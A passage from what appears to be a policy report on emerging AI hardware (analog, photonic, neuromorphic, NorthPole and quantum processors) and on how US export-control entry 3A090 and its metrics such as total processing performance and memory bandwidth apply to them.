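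Precision is the main difficulty. Wong and colleagues put the limit for one cell at about 6 to 12 bits. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) gives a lower figure for resistive memory, usually 4 bits in practice, and measured chips are closer to that. Designers can get more precision by splitting a weight between grids. The weight 13, for example, is 1101 in binary, so one grid can store 11 (three) and another 01 (one). For an input of 5, the grids return 15 and 5. Digital logic multiplies the first result by four and adds the second, giving 65, which is 5 × 13. This requires a second grid and a second set of conversions, and the converters already account for much of the chip's area and energy use.

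Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated how these errors affect ordinary models. They assumed resistive memory and 6-bit output converters, and tested each model one day after programming, by which time the stored weights had drifted. The language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0% accuracy on their tests. Their correction method, which needs no retraining, raised it to 72.2%. The method mixes the weights mathematically before programming, so that a few large values no longer use up most of a cell's range, and undoes the mixing digitally afterwards.

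This matters for the software question because the usual remedy had been to retrain a model to tolerate analog errors, sometimes on billions of tokens. But the largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, and all the results come from simulation. The input and output layers stayed digital, as did the main calculations in attention, the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another. Attention stayed digital because both sets of numbers in those calculations change with every prompt, so the chip cannot store either in advance.

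### What analog chips have run

Real chips have run much smaller models. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio and colleagues, 2023) reports running a speech model with 45 million weights, stored in more than 140 million cells of phase-change memory. The chip had no digital cores, so a separate computer handled the auxiliary work.

A newer IBM and Micron prototype improves mainly on storage. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a logic chip bonded to flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. The prototype holds about 24 million weights, and its errors were equivalent to those from using 3- to 4-bit weights. It ran an image-recognition network of 11 million weights with 95.96% accuracy on a ten-category test, compared with 96.39% in software. On a harder hundred-category test, it scored 76.57%, compared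 with 79.8% in software. Software again performed everything except the matrix multiplication.

Narayanan and colleagues estimate that the prototype fits 4.8 million weights in a square millimetre, about 70 times as many as the 2023 speech chip. At that density, 100 billion weights would need about 20,000 square millimetres of silicon, or 25 chips of 800 square millimetres each. At the speech chip's density, they would need more than 1,800 chips of that size. Storage is therefore no longer an obvious reason to rule out analog chips for large models.

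The prototype's speed and energy efficiency are less remarkable. It stacks its weights in tiers and can compute with only one tier at a time, which limits its peak speed to 2.9 trillion operations a second. An 800-square-millimetre chip built the same way would reach roughly 460 trillion. The prototype performs 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt, while the two earlier phase-change chips in the same comparison reached about 10 and 20. A digital in-memory chip from 2026 reached 62.8 at full 8-bit precision, but it holds only about 130,000 weights and its figure excludes the energy used to reload them.

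Narayanan and colleagues used a bonding method suited to prototypes, but they note that manufacturers already bond whole wafers together with good yields. This makes volume production more plausible for their design than for most. Software was the larger obstacle when Khan, de Lima and colleagues surveyed the field in *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2023). They quoted Meta engineers who had considered processing in memory for their own workloads and named programming as perhaps its biggest challenge.

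Wong and colleagues propose to reduce the dependence on outside chips by performing the remaining operations in memory. Their chip combines analog grids, which multiply matrices, with digital grids, which use memory cells as logic gates and can build any other operation from them. They calculate that it would run language models about 41 times faster than analog grids attached to an ordinary processor. That result is useful to designers, but a regulator would want a comparison with current GPUs, because analog grids slowed by an ordinary processor are a weak baseline.

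### Training on analog cells

Training is harder because the chip has to change the weights repeatedly. Each change wears the cell slightly, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists this wear among the reasons analog training remains an open problem for most kinds of model. The changes are also imprecise, because an electrical pulse cannot change a cell's conductance by less than a fixed amount, and a pulse that raises conductance may have a different effect from one that lowers it.

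*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that splits training between analog and digital hardware. Analog grids run the model forwards and carry the error backwards. Digital chips calculate how each weight should change, because that calculation tolerates very little rounding. If one training example would raise a weight by 10.0 and another would lower it by 9.9, the net change is only 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can wipe it out.

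A digital buffer accumulates changes that are too small to apply to a cell. If the smallest possible step is 0.01 and the training software computes a change of 0.003 each time, the buffer holds 0.003, then 0.006, then 0.009. At 0.012, it sends one pulse to the cell and keeps the remaining 0.002.

This method leaves a third of the training operations, and all the updating of the weights, to digital chips. Training usually takes six operations per weight per token. Two run the model forwards and two carry the error back. The digital chips do the other two, which calculate the changes to the weights.

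Wu and colleagues simulated training analog models of up to 123 million weights, while most earlier studies had stopped at a few million. The analog system did worse than digital training at every size, and its error fell slightly more slowly as models grew, in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power −0.231, compared with −0.238 for digital training. If both trends continued to 100 billion weights, the relative gap would widen by about 5%, but five model sizes are far too few to support that extrapolation.

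Training also used very little compute. If the largest model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, as is usual in the scaling protocol that Wu and colleagues followed, it needed roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. The EU's threshold is more than five million times higher. Analog hardware could matter to regulators for inference well before it does for training.

### Light for arithmetic and light for links

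In a simple photonic multiplier, the input sets the brightness of a beam and the weight sets how much of the beam a modulator lets through. A beam of brightness 8 that passes through a modulator set to one half comes out at 4. A detector that receives several beams adds up their brightness. Many designs instead split beams and recombine them, so the light waves reinforce or cancel each other. Several colours can also pass through the same circuit at once, each carrying its own numbers.

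The arithmetic is fast, but the inputs and outputs are stored in electronic memory, and converting them uses energy. Larger grids do more arithmetic per conversion. A 16-by-16 grid performs 256 multiply-accumulates for 32 conversions (16 inputs and 16 outputs), or 8 per conversion, while a 128-by-128 grid performs 64 per conversion. Patel and Singh cite an analysis that found the same pattern for whole language models, with optical hardware saving energy mainly when the model is large and many requests run together.

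Attention is also a problem because both sets of numbers being multiplied keep changing. A 128-by-128 chip must reset 16,384 weights for each new matrix, which uses up much of the saving. *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026) describes a design whose optical cores accept two changing inputs. Its delay was less than a twelfth that of earlier photonic accelerators, but a comparison with a GPU matters more to a buyer.

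The most capable photonic processor in the survey *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) has four 128-by-128 cores stacked on digital control chips. It ran an image-recognition network, a very small language model called BERT-tiny and programs that play Atari games. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electronic power, or 0.84 trillion per watt. A table in the survey mistakenly gives 65.5 trillion *per watt*, which overstates the processor's efficiency by a factor of 78.

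A smaller chip shows how far photonic training has to go. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a 16-by-16 core that learned XOR, a function with only four possible inputs that returns 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The core also ran a four-layer language model that sorts news articles into categories, including its attention calculations. To do this, the researchers cut every matrix into 16-by-16 pieces and fed them through one at a time. That is practical for a small model, but a single 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, a plausible size in a large model, would need 262,144 pieces.

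Optical links, which only move data between ordinary chips, are much closer to wide use than photonic arithmetic. Patel and Singh class photonic arithmetic as research but describe Passage, an optical link from the American company Lightmatter, as an "early product". They put its total capacity at 114 terabits a second. At that rate, moving the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model would take about a hundredth of a second, compared with 11 seconds over a 100-gigabit link.

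A faster link lets more chips work as one system, but it doesn't make the speed of each chip any harder to state. When a product announcement uses the word "photonic", officials should therefore ask whether the device computes with light or only sends data with it.

### Neuromorphic chips

An artificial neuron on a spiking chip adds up the signals it receives and sends out a spike when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and signals of 3, 4 and 3 arrive, the neuron spikes after the third signal and resets to zero. Neurons that receive no spikes do no computation. If 50 of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spike, it performs 50 additions, whereas a conventional chip would normally perform 1,000 multiply-accumulates.

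Spikes also make training difficult. The standard method adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, but a small change usually has no effect on whether a neuron spikes, and occasionally makes it start or stop spiking abruptly. Developers can replace the spike with a smooth approximation during training, or train an ordinary network on GPUs and convert it to a spiking one afterwards. Some chips instead use local rules, which strengthen or weaken a connection according to the timing of spikes at its two ends. These rules let a device keep learning while in use, but give it little information about the network's overall error.

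The best published results for spiking chips are on small tasks. Kashif and colleagues cite a test in which Intel's Loihi 2 chip used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs used 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much. But recognising one digit leaves most of a GPU idle. The result supports using spiking chips in sensors and medical devices, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on a language model. Kashif and colleagues also report small production runs and problems integrating the chips with conventional software.

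### The NorthPole test

IBM's NorthPole is the usual example of a brain-inspired chip that runs a language model. Its layout is modelled on the brain, but its designers describe it as an ordinary clocked digital chip, whereas Kashif and colleagues treat it as event-driven. Each of its 256 cores performs 4,096 4-bit operations per clock cycle. NorthPole is therefore closer to Groq's chips, which also keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM, than to a spiking chip like Loihi.

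*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a model with 3 billion weights on a server with 16 NorthPole cards. Each of the model's 14 layers occupied one card, and the final output stage occupied the other two. The cards kept all the weights and the key-value cache in their own memory and passed only small intermediate results to one another. The server handled 28 requests at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer.

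IBM's researchers trained the model without using NorthPole, first at 16-bit precision on a trillion tokens of computer code, then on a further 8.5 billion tokens so that it would tolerate 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit version did almost as well as the original on a programming test, scoring 0.292 against 0.300.

The 16 cards produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. For comparison, the researchers ran the same model on four kinds of Nvidia GPU. The GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit intermediate values, because the researchers knew of no GPU software that kept both at 4 bits. The results for single GPUs depended heavily on how many requests each handled at once.

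| Processor | Requests at once | Tokens a second per card | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| A100 | 64 | 3,190 | 20.1 | 7.98 |
| L4 | 1 | 108 | 9.26 | 1.50 |
| L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 46.3 | 19.2 |

NorthPole's 73-fold advantage in energy efficiency is over an H100 that serves one user. The advantage falls to about 9 times when the H100 serves 16 users, and to 2.2 times against the L4, a low-power GPU, with 64 users. NorthPole still answered each user much faster than any of the GPUs, despite its older manufacturing process (12 nanometres, against 4 to 7 for the GPUs). This is good evidence that keeping the whole model in on-chip memory suits fast inference. Appuswamy and colleagues credit memory bandwidth first and lower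 precision second.

The energy figures are rough. The researchers used one fixed power value for each GPU, however busy it was, and acknowledge that this may understate GPU efficiency. They also counted only the cards and left out the servers. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) later described a rack of 288 cards that draws 30 kilowatts, or 104 watts per card, compared with 42 watts for the card alone in the earlier test. With the servers included, the 3-billion-weight model yields about 17 tokens a second per watt. The GPU figures leave out servers too, so the ranking may not change, but the card-only figure of 42 tokens a second per watt is too high for estimating a data centre's electricity needs.

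Efficiency also fell sharply with a larger model. The rack runs three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, each on 84 cards and serving 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token. In total, it produces about 30,000 tokens a second, or one token a second per watt. The model is less than three times the size of the earlier one, but the rack produces about a seventeenth as many tokens. The higher precision of this model's 8-bit intermediate values probably explains part of the loss. The longer chain of cards also reduced output, because on-chip memory limited each copy to 28 users, too few to keep 84 cards busy.

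DeBole and colleagues describe how they would place a 120-billion-weight model on 440 cards but do not report running it. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would fill the core memory of about 2,600 cards, or nine racks, not counting the memory needed for users' data.

The test measured inference with a small model on a specialised digital chip. The rack's peak is 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or about 400 trillion per card. Its peak efficiency, 3.8 trillion operations a second per watt for the complete rack, is close to the 4.2 trillion that IBM's own analog flash prototype reached for the circuit alone. The two figures are for different precisions, but they suggest that good digital design can achieve much of the energy saving that researchers expect from analog.

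### Quantum processors

A quantum processor, or QPU, holds numbers in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. A program applies a series of operations, called gates, so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones tend to reinforce each other. Measuring the qubits returns a single string of ordinary bits. A conventional computer therefore has to prepare the problem, read the result and usually do much else.

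*Hybrid quantum-classical algorithms in the noisy intermediate-scale quantum era and beyond* (Callison and Chancellor, 2022) lists nine steps for Shor's algorithm, which finds the factors of a number, and only one of them uses a quantum circuit. To factor 15, for example, a conventional computer picks a number such as 7. It then uses a measurement from the QPU to work out how often the remainders repeat when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so the pattern has length 4. The conventional computer raises 7 to half that length, which gives 49, and finds that 15 shares the factor 3 with 48 and the factor 5 with 50.

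Experiments in machine learning often use a loop instead:

1. The conventional computer chooses settings for the gates.
2. The QPU runs a short circuit with those settings many times, and the computer records the measurements.
3. The conventional computer calculates a score from the results.
4. It changes the settings to improve the score and calls the QPU again.

Short circuits suit present machines because errors build up with every gate. Longer programs need error correction, which spreads each unit of information over many physical qubits. The QPU regularly measures some of these qubits for signs of error, and a conventional computer works out what went wrong and how to repair it, which can require a lot of computing. Callison and Chancellor do not call an algorithm hybrid merely because it relies on error correction, since the algorithm itself would be the same on a perfect machine.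 That definition is sensible for theorists, but an official taking stock of hardware should list the supporting chips whether or not the algorithm counts as hybrid.

### Would a QPU speed up training?

The case that quantum computers could matter for AI starts from their proven advantages on other problems. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers far faster than any known conventional method. Grover's algorithm finds one item among *N* in about 0.79 × √*N* steps, so searching a million items takes about 785 steps, compared with an average of half a million on a conventional computer. Researchers have also run small machine-learning experiments on existing QPUs. If someone found a way to express training a large model as a problem whose structure quantum algorithms can exploit, the gain could be very large.

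Grover's advantage does not carry over to training as developers now do it, because training does not search blindly through combinations of weights. If a model had 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and Grover's algorithm would need almost 10¹⁵ steps to find the best one. Ordinary training adjusts 70 billion weights by calculating from each batch of text which direction to move every weight.

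Getting data in and out of a quantum computer is also a problem for AI training. At a million tokens a second, loading LLaMA-3 70B's 15 trillion training tokens once would take almost six months, and a quantum algorithm may have to reload its data on every run because measurement destroys the quantum state. The finished weights take up 1.1 trillion bits at 16-bit precision, while 1,000 error-corrected qubits return at most 1,000 bits per run. Reading out the model would therefore take more than a billion runs, even if every bit returned were new and correct. Algorithms that need little data and give a short answer, such as Shor's, avoid both problems.

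These arguments do not rule out a quantum speed-up for training, but it would require a new method as well as a much better machine. Callison and Chancellor expect QPUs to work as specialised assistants to conventional computers even after error correction succeeds. On that view, data centres would add QPUs to their inventories and keep their GPUs.

### Expected dates

Few of the works discussed here give dates for the hoped-for advances. An empty cell in the table below means that none of them gives a date. Individual makers may have their own roadmaps, and an official should ask for these and compare them with that maker's earlier promises.

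| Hardware | Pilot | Commercial inference | Large-scale training | Who expects what, and how earlier plans turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | | | | In 2023, Khan and colleagues expected newer memories gradually to replace or supplement SRAM. In 2026, Narayanan and colleagues reported a prototype |
| Optical links between digital chips | | Early product by 2026 | | Patel and Singh |
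| Photonic arithmetic | | | | Patel and Singh still classed it as research in 2026, nine years after its first notable demonstration |
| Spiking neuromorphic chips | | | | Kashif and colleagues describe a move from laboratories into real use, mainly in small devices |
| NorthPole (digital) | 2025 | | | In 2024, Appuswamy and colleagues planned larger models on larger systems. DeBole and colleagues reached 8 billion weights in 2025 |
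| Quantum processors | | | | Callison and Chancellor expect a lasting role as specialised assistants |

Even NorthPole, a digital chip with working software and strong results, went at least three years without an announced product. Its designers published the chip in 2023, a 16-card server in 2024 and a full rack in late 2025, which they still called a research prototype. That autumn, IBM (2025) put a different AI accelerator, Spyre, on general sale. Dharmendra Modha, who founded the group behind NorthPole, marked 22 years of the group's work in July 2026 and announced his own start-up in August.

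New chip designs also take time to correct. Modha (2026) writes in *False Positives and False Negatives* that a mistake in a design that has gone to the factory "costs a year and the budget". No analog chip has yet trained even a 100-million-weight language model. Designers would need to build one that can, enlarge it and then connect many together. If each stage takes one new chip and one year, large-scale analog training could not begin before about 2029, even without mistakes. Photonic training is further behind, at the stage of learning XOR, a two-input logic function. Both technologies could be used for inference sooner, because an operator can program the weights once and leave the difficult steps to a digital chip alongside.

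## Deciding which chips a rule covers

A rule needs a definition that an exporter can apply to a single product. The most detailed definition in use is entry 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List, which sets out the advanced chips that may need an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the list, has changed the entry several times since creating it in October 2022, so the first step in applying it is to find the current text.

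The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full entry as of February 2025. Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, that rule changed who needs a licence and which exceptions exist. The guide lists no change to the thresholds that define a covered chip.

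### Total processing performance

The entry applies to chips with at least one "digital processing unit", and its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. An exporter works it out in four steps:

1. Take the highest rate of multiply-accumulates that the manufacturer claims, in trillions a second, and double it, because each one counts as two operations.
2. Multiply by the length in bits of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies together.
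3. Repeat this for each number format and keep the highest result.
4. If the chip has several processing units, add up their results.

Suppose a chip performs 125 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. That counts as 250 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 250 × 16, or 4,000. If the same chip performs 550 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP in that format is 550 × 8, or 4,400, and the exporter must use the higher figure.

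Multiplying by bit length corrects for the different number formats in which companies advertise their chips' speeds. Google's headline figure for TPU 8t, 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations a second, is 2.7 times Ironwood's 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations. Their TPP scores are 50,400 and 36,912, so the newer chip's score is only about 1.4 times as high. TPP also excludes the speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in a table of weights, which their makers often include in advertised figures.

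Because TPP is a theoretical peak, an exporter can calculate it from a brochure without running the chip. The calculation is harder for an FPGA, whose speed depends on the circuit the buyer loads. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reports that one company said programmable chips have no inherent calculating ability and asked for a manual. The Bureau considered writing one but decided to simplify the formula instead. FPGAs remain on the entry's list of examples, so their exporters have to work out the fastest arithmetic that any circuit loaded onto the chip could achieve.

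### Performance density and the two tiers

The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The Bureau added it in 2023 to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip with a TPP of 5,100 and 750 square millimetres of logic silicon has a performance density of 6.8. If a manufacturer divides the design into three chips of 250 square millimetres, each has a TPP of only 1,700 but the same performance density.

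TPP and density together put a chip in one of two tiers. The upper tier is 3A090.a and the lower is 3A090.b.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,000 has a density of 5.0 if its silicon measures 800 square millimetres, which puts it in the lower tier. With 600 square millimetres of silicon, its density is 6.67 and it moves to the upper tier, although it is no faster. The boundary between the two tiers is about 676 square millimetres.

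The tier affects how an exporter can sell the chip. In 2023 the Bureau created a licence exception for lower-tier data-centre chips. An exporter using the exception notifies the Bureau 25 days before a first sale to China and can proceed if the Bureau does not object. Upper-tier data-centre chips do not qualify.

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 that was not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside both tiers, whatever its density. The Bureau introduced this exclusion to keep the entry from gradually covering ordinary consumer chips as they improved. As a result, two products with identical silicon can have a different legal status because of how the company sells them.

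When calculating density, the Bureau counts only the area of logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern factories use. A chip made entirely with an older process has a counted area of zero, so the formula cannot produce a density. Many experimental devices use older processes, so this could matter for them if their TPP ever reached 1,600.

The table below applies the measure to chips described earlier, regardless of whether the United States could control their sale.

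| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Tier if sold for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8i | 10,100, labelled as 4-bit by Google and as 8-bit elsewhere | 40,400 or 80,800 | Upper |
| TPU Ironwood | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | Upper |
| Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 | Upper |
| Ascend 910B | 320 at 16 bits, with estimates from 280 to 400 | 5,120, or 4,480 to 6,400 | Upper at the usual figure; depends on area at the lowest |
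| NorthPole | About 400 at 4 bits | About 1,600 | Neither |

NorthPole reaches or nearly reaches the lowest TPP threshold, but its silicon covers about 800 square millimetres. Its performance density is therefore about 2, and a chip with that TPP would need a density of 3.2 for the rule to cover it. In IBM's test, a server of NorthPole chips answered each user faster than any of the GPUs did.

### High-bandwidth memory

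A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The control matters because a country that can make fast processors may still need to import memory for them. Huawei, for example, needed imported memory for its processors.

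The test is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package, and the threshold is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack running at the standard's maximum of 819 gigabytes a second would score about 7.4 if its package measured 110 square millimetres. The paragraph applies to any dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) above this threshold, even if it does not follow the industry's HBM standard, but not to static random-access memory (SRAM).

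Once a manufacturer has joined HBM to a processor, the memory control no longer applies if the "dominant function" of the combined product is processing. The exporter then looks only at TPP and density. The dominant function is clear for a GPU surrounded by memory stacks, but less clear for hybrid designs in which the base layer of a memory stack does some of the computing. Suppose such a stack has a TPP of 500. If its dominant function is memory, the HBM control covers it, but if its dominant function is processing, its TPP is too low for either tier. The Bureau offers no test for dominant function, though it specifies that a stack stays under the memory control if its logic only manages the memory and the connection to it.

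The Bureau has a simpler rule for hybrid machines. A companion entry, 4A090, covers general-purpose computers that contain even one 3A090 chip, so a server with one covered accelerator and seven uncovered ones is controlled. Specialised equipment such as a DNA sequencer falls under other entries.

### The analog wording that disappeared in 2023

The first version of 3A090 explicitly included analog chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set a threshold of 4,800. For digital units, it multiplied speed by bit length, much as in TPP. For analog units, it multiplied speed by 8, as if every operation were 8-bit, so an analog chip reached the threshold at 600 trillion operations a second. For a chip with both kinds of unit, the two results were added. The Bureau's list of relevant units included memristors (a type of resistive memory cell), photonic processors and spiking units.

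The October 2023 rewrite removed the analog paragraph, the rule for adding analog and digital results, and the list of units. The new text covers chips with "one or more digital processing units". The Bureau described the change as a simplification, made after companies complained that they could calculate a chip's operations in several ways. Its explanation of the new wording does not mention analog units. The evidence fits an accidental omission better than a decision to leave analog chips uncontrolled, but it isn't conclusive.

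The companies had good reason to complain. Under the 2022 text, a unit that updated its output from *N* inputs performed 2*N* − 1 operations, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. For one column of an analog grid with 512 inputs and 512 weights, *N* is 1,024, which gives 2,047 operations each time the column is used. The usual convention counts the column's 512 multiply-accumulates as 1,024 operations, so the 2022 formula gives almost twice as many.

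That difference could have decided whether a chip was covered. Scaled up to 800 square millimetres, IBM and Micron's analog flash prototype would perform roughly 460 trillion operations a second by the usual count. Multiplying that by 8 gives 3,680, but an exporter who applied the 2*N* − 1 formula literally would get about 7,400. The same text required exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed, so it supported both answers.

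Digital chips had a similar problem. The 2022 text defined bit length as that of the longest input or output, but many chips multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total at 32 bits. At 300 trillion operations a second, such a chip scored 2,400 if the exporter counted 8 bits and 9,600 if they counted 32. The current text resolves this by counting only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

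The rewrite left two gaps for analog and photonic chips. A chip that computes entirely with analog currents or light has no digital processing unit, so on a plain reading it falls outside both tiers at any speed. Most practical designs are hybrids, and their status is uncertain. For example, a hybrid chip might perform 550 trillion operations a second in analog grids with 8-bit inputs, and another 50 trillion on digital cores at 16 bits. Under the 2022 rule it would have scored 4,400 plus 800, or 5,200, which was over the threshold. If only the digital cores count today, it scores 800. But under the technical note, exporters must add up "all processing units" on the chip, and if those include the analog grids, the total is still 5,200.

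TPP counts only multiply-accumulates, but the neurons in digital spiking chips can add without multiplying. The 2022 text included spiking units but counted every unit as working at once. For a neuron with one input in twenty active, this overstates the work twentyfold.

None of this matters much yet, since no analog or photonic chip described so far comes close to the old threshold. The photonic processor with four cores reached 65.5 trillion operations a second, which would have given it a score of 524. A regulator could restore the analog paragraph now with little disruption, provided it also set the counting method, including a bit length. Eight bits is generous, because measured analog chips behave more like 3- or 4-bit devices. At 4 bits, the enlarged flash chip would score 1,840 instead of 3,680.

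### The missing link test

The 2022 entry covered only chips that met a processing-speed test and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with chips other than memory. A very fast processor with slower links was therefore not covered. The Bureau later concluded that some uncovered chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the covered ones.

Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) reported that the 2023 rule removed the link test. But in that rule, the Bureau told a commenter that it was keeping the test. The February 2025 entry has no link test, so Mondaq was right. An official who relied on the Bureau's explanation instead of the entry would have applied the wrong test.

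### The H20 and the speed of memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rewrite. By the usual published figures, it performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 814 square millimetres of silicon. That gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, both just below the lower tier's thresholds, which would have covered the chip at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times as high.

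The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it is about a fifth faster at running LLaMA-3 8B for one user. Its 96 gigabytes of memory supply data at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. The chip must read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights for every token, so the H20 can generate at most about 250 tokens a second for one user, and the H100 about 209. The H100 could reach 256 only if each of its five memory stacks ran at the standard's maximum of 819 gigabytes a second.

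The H100 is faster than the H20 when the chips serve many users. With 16-bit weights, each additional user adds about one operation for every byte the chip reads. The H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 users, and the H100 at about 295. The H20 is also nearly seven times slower at processing prompts and at the arithmetic of training. TPP therefore measures the capacity to train large models, as intended, but it is a poor measure of how quickly a chip can generate text. The distinction between training and generating text has become less useful to regulators now that developers use inference chips to generate the attempts from which a model learns.

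In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government would require a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials thereby added a memory criterion for particular products without putting one in the general definition. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

### The January 2026 limits and on-chip memory

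The US government included a memory bandwidth limit in a published rule in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export chips from the United States to China and Macau. Officials used to presume they would refuse them. They now review an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets further conditions. The Bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify.

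A chip has to meet both limits. Ironwood meets neither, with a TPP of 36,912 and a memory bandwidth of 7,380 gigabytes a second. A chip with a TPP of only 5,000 would also fail if its memory bandwidth were 8,000 gigabytes a second. Total DRAM bandwidth includes the bandwidth of memory both inside the processor's package and elsewhere on the board. If some of the memory sits behind a link, the exporter must count its bandwidth as either link bandwidth or DRAM bandwidth.

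These limits affect only chips that already need a licence, and the definition in 3A090 still has no memory criterion. A chip like the H20 with twice the memory bandwidth would still fall below the lower tier on TPP and density. Unless officials imposed a separate licence requirement, as they did for the H20, there would be no licence application and the January test would not apply. This order of tests makes little sense if the government is concerned about inference.

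The memory limit also counts only DRAM, so it does not constrain chips like NorthPole and Groq's that keep a model's weights in SRAM. In IBM's test, NorthPole's cards used effectively no DRAM bandwidth for the model. An SRAM chip can therefore meet the memory limit however quickly it generates text, and only its TPP can disqualify it from individual review. A wafer-sized processor would probably exceed the TPP limit of 21,000, but a small inference chip would not.

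The argument for leaving SRAM out is reasonable, though it depends on the size of the model. Each chip holds so little SRAM that a buyer needs a great many chips to run a large model, and a shipment of that size is easier to notice. But an 8-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight fills 4 gigabytes, so about 11 chips with 384 megabytes of SRAM each could hold it.

Adding SRAM bandwidth to the total could bring ordinary processors under the rule, because every modern processor contains some SRAM. Suppose a server processor has 128 cores, each of which can read 64 bytes from its own SRAM 2.5 billion times a second. Together the cores can read 20,480 gigabytes a second, more than three times the January limit. A better rule would count SRAM bandwidth only for chips with enough SRAM to hold a stated amount of a model's weights.

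### When ordinary processors qualify

A speed threshold can cover too much, including server processors (CPUs). Manufacturers now build small matrix units into CPU cores so that the processors can run AI models without a separate accelerator. If each of the 128 cores in the example performs 512 multiply-accumulates per tick, the whole chip performs about 328 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is then 5,243, which puts it in the upper tier regardless of its area. Server processors do not qualify for the exclusion for chips outside data centres, because companies sell them for data centres.

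Such a CPU is much less useful for AI than its TPP suggests. If its memory supplies 600 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most about 37 tokens a second with LLaMA-3 8B. The H20 can generate about 250 with less than half the TPP. Under 3A090's general thresholds, the CPU would be in the stricter tier, while the H20 would be in neither tier.

The United States has faced this problem before. Until 2006 it measured computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance, which included operations on short numbers. By then, cheap processors had instructions for using short numbers to handle video and sound. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the formula overstated these processors' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two, and arguably understated the ability of a specialised type of supercomputer.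 The Bureau therefore adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance. Counting operations on short numbers was misleading when the concern was scientific computing. Short numbers are now the main format for AI, but ordinary chips are again acquiring a feature that once distinguished specialised ones.

Covering too many chips burdens legitimate trade. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that companies without export specialists would restrict legitimate sales out of caution. Another estimated that the rules required analysing or labelling tens of millions of items. The Bureau replied that it had simplified the entry and made the controls more focused. A higher TPP threshold for processors with slow DRAM would exempt most CPUs, but it would also exempt inference chips that rely on SRAM, so the rule would also need the SRAM test.

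### Quantum processors

TPP has no meaning for a quantum processor (QPU), which does not perform a fixed number of multiply-accumulates. The United States controls quantum computers under a separate entry, added in 2024, that is based on both the number of working qubits and the error rate of their operations.

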